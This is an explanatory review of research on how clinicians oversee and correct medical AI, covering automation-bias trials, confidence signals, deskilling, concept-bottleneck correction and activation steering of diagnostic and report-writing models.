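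*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Beside each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. They were free to ignore it. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

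These figures are a poor guide to error rates in practice, because no hospital would knowingly keep software that was wrong 30% of the time. But a radiologist who expects errors to be rare has even less reason to look for them. Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a similar pattern among nearly 800 people who used a dermatology AI that explained its reasoning. The AI's wrong answers had much less influence on people with more clinical training, but they still had some.

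### A trial with planted errors

One possible remedy is to train doctors in the weaknesses of AI. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025.

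Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written descriptions of patients). They could use their ordinary references and, if they wished, read a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unmodified recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with errors planted in three of the six. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

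| Average score | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with correct advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the 14-point gap across all six works out to a loss of about 28 points on those three. If the roughly 30% who never consulted ChatGPT lost nothing, the loss among those who did was about 40 points. Both figures are rough, because a physician who spotted one error may also have become more suspicious of the correct advice.

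The harder problem is that the trial had no comparison group without access to ChatGPT. Some physicians in the second group may have been unable to diagnose a case on their own but would have got it right with correct advice. They widen the gap between the groups as much as physicians who had the right answer and abandoned it because of ChatGPT's advice. Only those who abandoned a right answer did worse than they would have without AI, and the trial can't show how many there were.

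The sample was small, but the effect was large enough to detect. AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's advance registration, gives a planned 25 physicians in each group and a smallest detectable difference of 8 points. The patients were fictitious, so the physicians could not examine them again or wait for a test result. Advice that is wrong half the time is also far worse than doctors would normally get. Planted errors may be more obvious or more tempting than a model's own mistakes.

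### Telling the doctor where to look

The physicians had learned in 20 hours of training that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but the training couldn't show them which three recommendations contained errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to supply that information in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. This time all 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, which contained errors in three of six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light.

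According to the registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the colour of the light depends on the average of three confidence ratings for the recommendation, one each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but short of 100%, and green only if all three ratings are 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and the ratings are 95%, 90% and 55%, the average is 80% and the doctor sees red. One of the three models also supplied the advice, so the light is only partly an independent opinion.

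The physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true gain could be trivial or large. The trial introduced the accuracy rate and the light together and can't separate their effects. The light probably contributed more, because the overall accuracy rate is the same for all six cases and gives a doctor no reason to doubt one suggestion more than another.

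Planted errors may also make the light seem more reliable than it is. When a researcher alters a sound recommendation, the result is something none of the three models would have written, which makes the error easier for them to detect. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, GPT-5.1 will often agree with it, and the other two models may agree as well because they were trained on much the same medical literature. The light would then be orange or even green for a wrong answer, and a doctor who had learned to rely on it would be less likely to check.

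Citations seem to have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and shows passages from guidelines and a textbook as evidence. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after reading CORA's answer and judging whether its sources supported it. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

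The risk came from cases where the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians who found no support for CORA's answer in its sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 such cases. When they thought a source did support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. A cited passage could be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't vary the citations experimentally, so physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to see support. Still, the pattern fits a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

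A reviewer needs information that looks different when the advice is wrong. The traffic light met that condition, at least for planted errors. A citation that looks equally convincing beside a right answer and a wrong one makes doctors more confident without helping them tell which is right.

### Good advice that doctors leave out

Doctors also reject correct advice. One cause is algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms the alternative. Good advice can also go unused because a doctor never asks the model, asks it badly, or reads a suggestion and forgets to include it. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that the same group of physicians trusted some incorrect outputs and distrusted some correct ones.

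*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to the problem, but the trial is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-4 in late 2023. Fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases, and half of them could use GPT-4 in addition to their normal references. Their median score was 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

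The trial doesn't show that the doctors had the right answer on their screens and ignored it. The doctors wrote their own prompts, and five of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had never used such a model. The marking scheme also favoured thoroughness. A correct final diagnosis earned two points, while the findings for and against three candidate diagnoses could earn 12. This gives a model that writes everything out an advantage over a doctor with ten minutes per case.

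Later trials found that doctors do gain from AI. NEJM Clinician reports that in a second trial by Goh's group, 92 physicians made decisions about treatment and testing, and those with GPT-4 performed better than those without it. According to *AI Consilium*, the physicians using GPT-4 also took longer and did not necessarily outperform GPT-4 alone.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), suspected that the problem was how doctors and the model worked together. They reused Goh and colleagues' cases and scoring but instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's and criticise both. Some of the 70 doctors saw GPT-4's analysis first, while others gave their own answer before seeing it.

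| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (means) | 75% | 85% with AI first, 82% with AI second | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues (means) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5%, calculated from their counts |

Better organisation of how doctors and the AI worked together seems to have recovered most of the loss in Everett and colleagues' trial. The overall difference between doctors who saw the AI's analysis first and those who answered first was within chance, though the former scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among those who answered first, the AI's contribution raised the score for these decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

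The order also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the AI's list, which was supposed to be independent, included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, the figure was 3%. A doctor who enters a diagnosis before asking the AI for a second opinion may largely get the same diagnosis back and mistake it for independent agreement.

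Wu and colleagues come closest to observing doctors leave good advice unused. They gave 101 American generalists real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, with identifying details changed. The physicians wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but still scored below leading models working alone. In the chat transcripts, GPT-5.4 made many appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out of their plans. Adding everything it suggested would have produced higher scores than either the plans they wrote or GPT-5.4's suggestions alone, because the physicians and the model each caught things the other missed.

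Some of this neglect may have been reasonable. Many of the items that models and doctors left out were counselling and follow-up, which a busy generalist might not think worth writing down, and the automatic marker counted anything unstated as missing. But copying the AI's plan would not have been safe. The individual models that Wu and colleagues tested made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Omissions are harder to catch than a wrong dose written in the plan, because a physician has to think about the case independently to notice that a test is missing.

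The model usually does best alone, but in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model made more accurate diagnoses than either the students or the model alone.

Chanda and colleagues' counts make it possible to work out when an override is worth having. In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. Let $q$ be the share of these disagreements in which the AI is right, $A$ the share of its good advice that physicians adopt, and $R$ the share of its bad advice that they resist. The share of disagreements that end in the right answer is then

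$$qA+(1-q)R.$$

CORA was right in 171 of the 219 disagreements, so $q$ was 0.78. Physicians adopted its good advice 110 of 171 times and resisted its bad advice 31 of 48 times, which makes both $A$ and $R$ about 0.64. They therefore ended with the right answer in 141 disagreements, or 64%. If they had accepted CORA's answer every time, they would have been right in 171, or 78%.

Automation bias caused the smaller part of the loss. Physicians gave up a correct answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times, but they passed over its correct answer 61 times. Even if wrong advice had never swayed them, they would have reached only 158. This count treats every mistake as equally serious, which is reasonable for exam questions but not for patients. As models improve, it also becomes harder for doctors to do better than they would by accepting every suggestion. When an AI is right in 95% of disagreements,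 a doctor who judges each one has to pick the right side more than 95% of the time, and the cases that justify the effort become very rare.

### Whether the skill survives

A doctor who rarely needs to overrule a machine may lose the ability to do it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors in Poland who regularly used such software performed without it. Before their centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the rate in colonoscopies done without AI afterwards was 22.4%, about a fifth lower.

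The study was observational, so AI may not be the cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the findings. In a before-and-after comparison, the rate would also fall if the doctors became busier or the later patients had fewer adenomas, even if no one had lost skill.

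A Norwegian trial, which shares an author with the Polish study, followed the same doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors and counted those that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate after AI was removed was no better or worse than the rate before it was introduced. The six experienced doctors' rates barely changed, from 28.3% before AI to 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

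This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The 95% interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. AI had also made no measurable difference to these doctors while it was on, and they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final stage, too few to say much about any of them.

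Both studies measured how well doctors find growths unaided, a skill that lets them notice polyps the software missed. Overriding the software also requires judging whether a marked spot is harmless, and a doctor could lose one of these skills while keeping the other. Hospitals that want to track unaided detection would have to switch the software off at intervals and count the growths doctors find, as the Norwegian researchers did.

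### Approving the advice afterwards

In most of these trials, the doctor has the AI's suggestion while working on the case. Google tested a different arrangement in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). Its system, g-AMIE, questions the patient by text and prepares the case, but its guardrails prohibit it from giving the patient any individual diagnosis or treatment advice. A primary care physician later reviews the case, edits the proposed advice and decides whether to authorise sharing it with the patient.

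The delay gives the physician time to think, and approval leaves a record of who made the decision. Delayed review suits patients who can wait until the afternoon, but it would not work for a taxi in traffic, where decisions must be immediate. One physician could also oversee many consultations without attending them.

Google's researchers compared g-AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians who interviewed simulated patients under the same ban on individual medical advice. g-AMIE followed the ban closely, and the overseeing physicians strongly preferred its consultations. The comparison may have put the clinicians at a disadvantage, since they don't normally take a history without saying what they think.

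A physician's preference for a draft is weak evidence that the physician would catch a mistake in it. A clear case summary that looks complete tends to discourage checking, and here the overseer hasn't met the patient. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the drafts, as Qazi and colleagues did. Some of the errors should be questions that the AI failed to ask, because the summary won't show that a patient has chest pain if the AI never asked about it and the patient never mentioned it.

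## Correcting a medical model through its data, its concepts and its internal state

A doctor who rejects a wrong suggestion protects one patient, but the model can make the same mistake with the next. Preventing this requires changing the model, or at least the step where it went wrong. Clinicians can edit the records a model learns from, and some models let them correct a single finding before the model reaches a diagnosis. Engineers can also alter the numbers inside a model while it runs.

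### Editing the training data

In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) asked 74 doctors, nurses and paramedics, some still in training, to improve a model that detects type 2 diabetes. The model used eight facts about each patient, including blood glucose, blood pressure, age and family history. Its training records, all from women, had several faults, including far more healthy patients than diabetic ones and many entries of zero. Clinical knowledge helps with faults like these because a nurse, for example, knows that a blood pressure of zero means nobody recorded it.

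The researchers randomly assigned 37 participants to manual editing and 37 to automated correction. The manual group chose which of the eight facts the model should use and set upper and lower limits for each. The automated group saw a list of problems the software had found, with an estimate of how much each one mattered, and chose which of the software's corrections to apply. Everyone had ten minutes to make the model as accurate as possible and could retrain it repeatedly.

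In the manual group, 84% of participants improved on the original model's accuracy, compared with 67% in the automated group. Of the versions people tried, 71% were improvements in the manual group and 51% in the automated group. Manual editing took many more clicks, but not significantly more rounds of retraining.

Trust barely changed in either group and did not correlate significantly with the accuracy a participant achieved. That is a little worrying, because someone who has just damaged a model should trust it less. Scores on a test of participants' understanding of the model rose significantly in the manual group but not in the automated one. However, the difference between the groups' gains could easily have arisen by chance, so the study doesn't show that editing data by hand teaches people more.

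Some participants in the manual group made the model worse, and one commented that "incorrect changes can be too risky" with medical data. Bhattacharya et al. recommend that a user's colleagues approve each edit, that AI specialists take part, and that the software keep earlier versions so users can undo mistakes.

Accuracy was also a narrow target, because it doesn't distinguish missed diagnoses from false alarms. Suppose that 30 of 100 patients have diabetes, and that a model finds 20 of them and wrongly flags 10 healthy people. It is right about 80 patients. After an edit, it wrongly flags nobody but finds only 12 of the diabetics, so it is right about 82 patients but leaves eight more undiagnosed. The researchers acknowledge that participants who repeatedly retrain a model to raise one score may also fit it to the quirks of a particular set of patients. A hospital would need to check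 an edited model on patients who played no part in the editing, and count missed diagnoses and false alarms separately.

### Correcting a concept

Editing data changes a model in ways that are hard to foresee. A concept bottleneck model can be corrected more precisely. It predicts human-readable concepts, then bases its decision on them, so a person can correct a concept and see the decision change. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), where one task was to grade arthritis from knee X-rays. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, for which the concepts could be the dots and streaks that dermatologists look for.

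In a simple version, the model gives each concept $j$ a value $c_j$ between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), multiplies it by a learned weight $w_j$, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$s = b + \sum_j w_j c_j, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

An invented melanoma model has a bias of $b=-3$, a weight of 3 for streaks and a weight of 2 for dots. For one lesion, it scores streaks at 0.1 and dots at 0.8. The total is $-3+0.3+1.6=-1.1$, which gives a 25% probability of melanoma. A dermatologist sees clear streaks and changes the 0.1 to 1. The total rises by $3\times(1-0.1)=2.7$ to 1.6, and the probability becomes 83%. The correction requires no retraining, and the record shows which finding the dermatologist disputed.

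*TRACE* (2026) reports the case of a real patient with glioblastoma, a brain tumour. The model underestimated the tumour's volume and concluded that the tumour had disappeared, when it was actually growing. Once the researchers entered the correct measurements, the model recalculated the change in volume, applied the standard clinical criteria and gave the right answer.

But an accurate correction can also make a diagnosis worse. Suppose the invented model examines a harmless mole that has dots but no streaks. It gets both wrong, scoring streaks at 0.9 and dots at 0.1. The two errors nearly cancel out, and the model puts the probability of melanoma at 48%. A dermatologist who notices and corrects only the dots score raises the probability to 85%, which makes an unnecessary biopsy more likely. Correcting the streaks score as well lowers it to 27%.

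Developers can train models to avoid such harm, but Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, show that less harm isn't always an improvement. They measure how a correction changes the model's loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right diagnosis. Harm is the average increase over all corrections, counting a correction that helped as zero. Useful gain is the average decrease, counted the same way. Therefore

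$$\text{loss after correction} = \text{loss before} + \text{harm} - \text{useful gain}.$$

Suppose a model has a harm of 0.10 and a gain of 0.30 from correction, for a net benefit of 0.20. A model that responds less strongly might have a harm of 0.04 and a gain of 0.12, for a net benefit of only 0.08. The second model looks safer because it responds less to the clinician's corrections, and a model that did not respond to them at all would have no harm.

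Lai and colleagues used three collections of breast ultrasound images to compare models trained to do well on average after a correction with models trained against the worst case. Starting from the same initial predictions, the worst-case models reduced harm but reduced useful gain by even more in all 21 comparisons. A hospital that chose by harm alone would have picked the less helpful model on all three collections.

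### Information that bypasses the concepts

Correction works only if the decision depends on the named concepts themselves. Leakage occurs when other information about the image reaches the decision through the concept values. Suppose a melanoma model has no concept for colour. It can still learn to score streaks at 0.31 for dark lesions and 0.22 for pale ones. A dermatologist would take both values to mean "probably no streaks", but the model's final step can use the difference to distinguish dark lesions from pale ones. When the dermatologist enters a definite 0 or 1, that colour information is lost, and the diagnosis may get worse even though the concept is now correct.

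Skirzyński and colleagues showed this with pictures of cartoon robots, where they knew every concept and the rule that sorted the robots into two types. When people's choice of concepts matched the rule, correcting the concepts raised a standard concept model's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. When another AI system had labelled the concepts for training, correcting them lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, barely better than chance.

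To find the cause, the researchers gave each model its own concept predictions back, rounded to 0 or 1. Accuracy fell by a similar amount even though rounding corrects no errors, because the models had been relying on the decimals. The same drop appeared in two real datasets.

How developers train a model affects how much it leaks. If they train the final step on the true concept labels, it can't learn to exploit the decimals because it never receives them. If they train both steps together, optimizing for the correct diagnosis pushes extra information into the concept values. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for concept values that contain more information about the image than they need. This reduced leakage and made corrections more effective, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. They tested it on pictures of birds,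 animals and objects, so the benefit for medical images is still unproven.

Whatever the training method, a clinician can't correct a concept that isn't on the model's list. In another of the robot experiments, 40% of the test robots had a type of foot that was missing from the concept list. With every listed concept corrected, the model got 77% of these robots right, compared with 92% of the others. Similarly, a dermatologist who spots an important sign that the designers left out has no concept to correct and can only override the diagnosis.

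Even a sensible restriction on a model can make human correction less effective. Clinicians may want to stop a model from treating a known danger sign as reassuring, so developers can fix whether a concept counts for or against a prediction. When Skirzyński and colleagues did this to a concept that the model detected badly, the model stopped using that concept, which was the one most in need of human correction. Accuracy before correction went up, but correcting every concept then added only 1 or 2 points, compared with about 8 without the restriction.

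### Perfect corrections and real clinicians

Most tests of concept correction involve no clinician. Researchers replace the model's wrong concepts with the answers in the dataset, as if someone had checked every image without error. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), such corrections raised the AUROC by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. The paper acknowledges that this method assumes the wrong concepts are known in advance.

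*NeRD* (2026) gave its simulated clinician an even greater advantage. The researchers corrected concepts in 73 images of skin lesions, all of which the model had misdiagnosed. Accuracy rose from 80.76% to 85.82%, with an average of 2.26 corrections per image. It could not have fallen, because no correctly diagnosed image was changed. A dermatologist would not know which diagnoses were wrong and would sometimes change a correct one to an incorrect one. Even with perfect answers applied only to misdiagnosed images, the corrections fixed only about a quarter of the model's mistakes.

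Establishing the true answers can also take more than one clinician. For the breast ultrasound images, two specialists described each image independently, and a third with 16 years of experience settled their disagreements. A radiologist working alone would sometimes differ from the final answer.

Correcting a concept helps, on average, only if the person is right about it more often than the model. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who was right about each robot concept 80% of the time and achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections did. The expert raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6% by correcting at most one concept per robot, but only to 86.0% by correcting every concept the model was unsure about, because many of those corrections overwrote correct predictions. A conventional image model with no concepts scored 88%.

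Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how useful a person's corrections will be. A language model making the corrections was right about roughly 80% of the concepts but achieved only 11% of the possible improvement. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that needed correction most often. A hospital would therefore need to measure how well its clinicians judge the findings its model gets wrong.

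### How engineers steer the internal state

Most language and image models have no layer of named concepts. As a model processes a case, it passes long lists of numbers from one layer to the next. These numbers make up its internal state, and activation steering adds a direction to them.

To find a direction for pneumonia, an engineer runs the model on examples with pneumonia and examples without it, and records the internal state at one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the averages:

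$$v = \bar h_{\text{positive}} - \bar h_{\text{negative}}.$$

The engineer usually scales $v$ to a length of 1. For each new case, the engineer then adds it to the state $h$ with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

If the state had only two numbers, its average might be (3, 1) for examples with pneumonia and (1, 1) for those without. The difference is (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. Steering at a strength of 4 adds four times this vector, so a new patient's state of (2, 1) becomes (6, 1). Real states have thousands of numbers, and the averages differ in many ways besides the disease. If the pneumonia examples also contain more affirmative sentences, the vector will partly encode saying "yes".

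A sparse autoencoder allows finer adjustments. It learns to split the model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and to rebuild the original state from them. In the radiology models described below, it had 32,768 features, with at most 64 active at a time. An engineer can set one feature to zero or double it, then add the resulting change to the model's state. Researchers often name a feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly, but the name is only a hypothesis about what the feature does.

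A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet would normally have to ask the developer to make either kind of change.

### A triage model that could not use what it contained

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such methods could make language models catch more medical emergencies. Of the 400 short cases used, 144 contained a hazard such as a severe allergic reaction or a risk of suicide. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, flagged 65 of the hazards (45%). Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 medical concepts, flagged 51 (35%). Both models are small and far weaker than today's leading systems, which may respond differently.

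Qwen seemed to contain the information it needed to do better. Basu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to separate hazards from harmless cases. They report a gap of 53 points by subtracting Qwen's 45% from the probe's AUROC of 98.2%, but the two figures measure different things. Comparing the number of correct answers is fairer and still shows a large gap. The probe classified about 385 of the 400 cases correctly, and Qwen about 281.

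Some of the probe's success may come from recognizing the source of the text rather than the medical hazard. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages or notes. A classifier that could only tell the physician's writing from the real messages and notes would get 320 of the 400 cases right. The probe did better, so it probably also detected some hazards.

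The researchers then tried four ways of changing the models' answers. A correction is a previously missed hazard that the model flags after the change, and a disruption is a previously flagged hazard that it now misses. The table gives the result the researchers highlight as best for each method.

| Method | Model | Corrections | Disruptions | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard concepts | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrections, 29 disruptions |
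| Raising sparse-autoencoder features | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrections, 0 disruptions |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None |
| "Truthfulness" vector, strength 10 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not completed at this strength |

The concept result looks like noise. It came from switching off hazard-related concepts, which seems unlikely to help a model notice hazards, and switching off random concepts corrected more cases. Steerling flagged 36% of the 132 hazards in this test. Answering each one again at random, with the same 36% chance of flagging it, would have produced about 30 corrections and 30 disruptions, close to the random control.

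Activation patching and the truthfulness vector are nearly the same method. Both add the average difference in activations between flagged and missed hazards, at neighbouring layers of Qwen, so their similar results aren't surprising. At a strength of 1, neither had any net benefit, and a random direction did as well as the truthfulness vector. At a strength of 5, the truthfulness vector gained a net 10 cases while a random direction lost 6, so the vector seems to contain something useful. The researchers ran out of computing time before finishing the random control at a strength of 10. Even at its best, the vector left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected.

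Even the 19 corrections are uncertain. The researchers detected warnings by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor", which missed answers such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised Qwen's original score from 65 hazards to 105. Qwen had probably flagged about half of the 79 "missed" hazards in different words, so some of the corrections may only be changes of wording. The researchers also tested the vector on the same hazards they used to build it, which tends to inflate results.

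Corrections and disruptions are counted only in cases with real hazards, so neither measures false alarms. A vector that made Qwen classify every case as an emergency would correct all 79 misses and disrupt nothing, but it would also send all 256 harmless cases to a doctor.

The researchers could read the hazards well from the model's internal state, but altering that state changed its answers little. A probe shows only that some pattern in the internal state goes along with hazards, and the model may not use that pattern when it writes its answer. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers can also make up for a change at one layer, because the same information reaches them by other routes, and that the decision to give a warning may depend on several directions at once.

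Almost all of Steerling's concept values were close to zero, and those linked to hazards averaged 0.053 in cases it flagged and 0.051 in cases it missed. Its named concepts apparently had little to do with whether it gave a warning, so changing them could not help much.

The failure of the sparse-autoencoder features is harder to interpret. The researchers had to train the autoencoder on these 400 cases alone, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at once, which is not very sparse. They changed 20 features at one layer. Changing the chosen features altered no results, and neither did changing random ones, so the edit may have been too weak to affect the output.

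A probe can still be useful without steering the model. Basu and colleagues propose using one as a separate alarm that refers suspicious cases to a person. The hospital could set the alarm's threshold in the ordinary way, and it would matter much less that the model fails to act on the information the probe detects.

### Pneumonia and the word "yes"

Steering looked much more successful in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues, 2026) until the researchers checked why. They asked three small models whether chest X-rays of children showed pneumonia and compared the strength of each model's "Yes" with that of its "No". The test set had 390 X-rays with pneumonia and 234 without.

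They measured success by the F1 score, which combines true positives ($TP$), false positives ($FP$) and false negatives ($FN$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

With the usual threshold of 0.5, Google's MedGemma scored 0.576 out of a possible 1. Adding a vector made from 30 statements describing pneumonia and 30 describing its absence raised the score to 0.868 without changing the model's weights.

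The researchers then built a vector from affirmative and negative answers unrelated to pneumonia, and it raised the score to 0.873. Pushing MedGemma towards "Yes" worked as well as pushing it towards pneumonia, because the model's original scores were too low for the threshold.

Suppose a model gives two children with pneumonia scores of 0.40 and 0.30, and two healthy children scores of 0.20 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, it misses both ill children. Adding 0.25 to every score gives 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35, which makes all four classifications correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would have the same effect. The model already ranked the children correctly, and the addition gave it no new information about pneumonia.

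Farina and colleagues tested this by setting a threshold for each version of the model on a separate set of 100 images. MedGemma then scored 0.891 without steering and between 0.885 and 0.899 with it, depending on the vector. None of the differences was distinguishable from chance. CheXOne, the second model, didn't improve reliably either. At the fixed threshold, its steered scores fell within or near the range that 20 random vectors produced.

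The third model, NV-Reason, did improve. Its score after choosing a threshold rose from 0.769 to 0.862 with the pneumonia statements and to 0.873 with a vector made from X-rays. Chance is an unlikely explanation for either gain. But 0.769 is also exactly the score one gets by calling every X-ray in the test set pneumonia:

$$\frac{2\times 390}{2\times 390+234}\approx 0.769.$$

The baseline for the steered model was therefore very weak. Before steering, NV-Reason gave almost no probability to either "Yes" or "No" as its next word, which suggests that the question was poorly suited to the model. Steering may have helped largely by making it answer in the expected form, and the researchers note that a better prompt might have done the same.

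### Reports with fewer omissions and more false findings

Steering by single features has had more encouraging results. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, used it on three models that write chest X-ray reports. They picked out about 500 features per layer that behaved differently in good and bad reports, then switched these off one at a time on 100 test cases and counted the errors. In later reports, they set a feature to zero if switching it off had reduced errors and doubled it if switching it off had increased them.

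This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed each feature and saw what happened. The whole procedure took about 27 hours of computing on one graphics processor, compared with about 350 to retrain the same model with reinforcement learning. On a combined measure of report quality, the three models improved by 5.4%, 7.2% and 17.0%.

Across 3,314 reports by RadVLM, the main model in the study, steering removed 654 missed findings but added 1,112 false findings, 168 wrong locations and 72 wrong judgements of severity. The quality score went up even though the total number of significant errors rose by 635.

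The score, called GREEN, explains how. If $M$ is the number of findings that match the radiologist's report and $E$ is the number of errors, then

$$\text{GREEN}=\frac{M}{M+E}.$$

Recovering a missed finding adds one to $M$ and takes one from $E$, so the numerator grows and the denominator stays the same. A false finding only adds one to the denominator. A report with 3 matches and 7 errors scores 0.30. Recovering one missed finding and adding two false ones raises the score to $4/12$, or 0.33, even though the report now has 8 errors.

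Recovering one finding while adding $k$ new errors raises the GREEN score whenever $k$ is less than $1/\text{GREEN}$. RadVLM started at about 0.28, so it could add roughly three and a half errors for each finding it recovered and still appear to improve. It added about two. Like a threshold, GREEN sets a trade-off between missed findings and new errors, but no hospital chose this one.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that the change is better than it looks from the raw count, because many of the added findings seem to come from repeated stock phrases, and a missed collapsed lung is worse than a needless remark about a normal heart. They also note that other quality measures rose, but acknowledge that at least two of those measures also give more weight to recovered findings than to false ones, which weakens this support.

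Their best evidence comes from a second collection of X-rays, which they had not used to choose the features. Steering reduced missed findings there by 850 and total errors by 713, so it added few new errors. A change in how readily the model mentions findings is unlikely to explain this result on its own. However, these counts also came from automatic measures, and radiologists would have to confirm that the recovered findings matter.

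Adjusting a feature could reduce one type of error while increasing another. Switching off one feature increased missed findings by 0.37 per report but reduced wrong locations by 0.08, so doubling it should have the opposite effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, found that such effects are partly predictable before steering a model, but the best predictors differed between models, so engineers would have to repeat the analysis for each one. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues identify features by their effect on errors rather than by medical meaning, so a radiologist can't dispute a feature the way a physician can dispute a rule about creatinine.

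### How to tell a better diagnosis from a moved threshold

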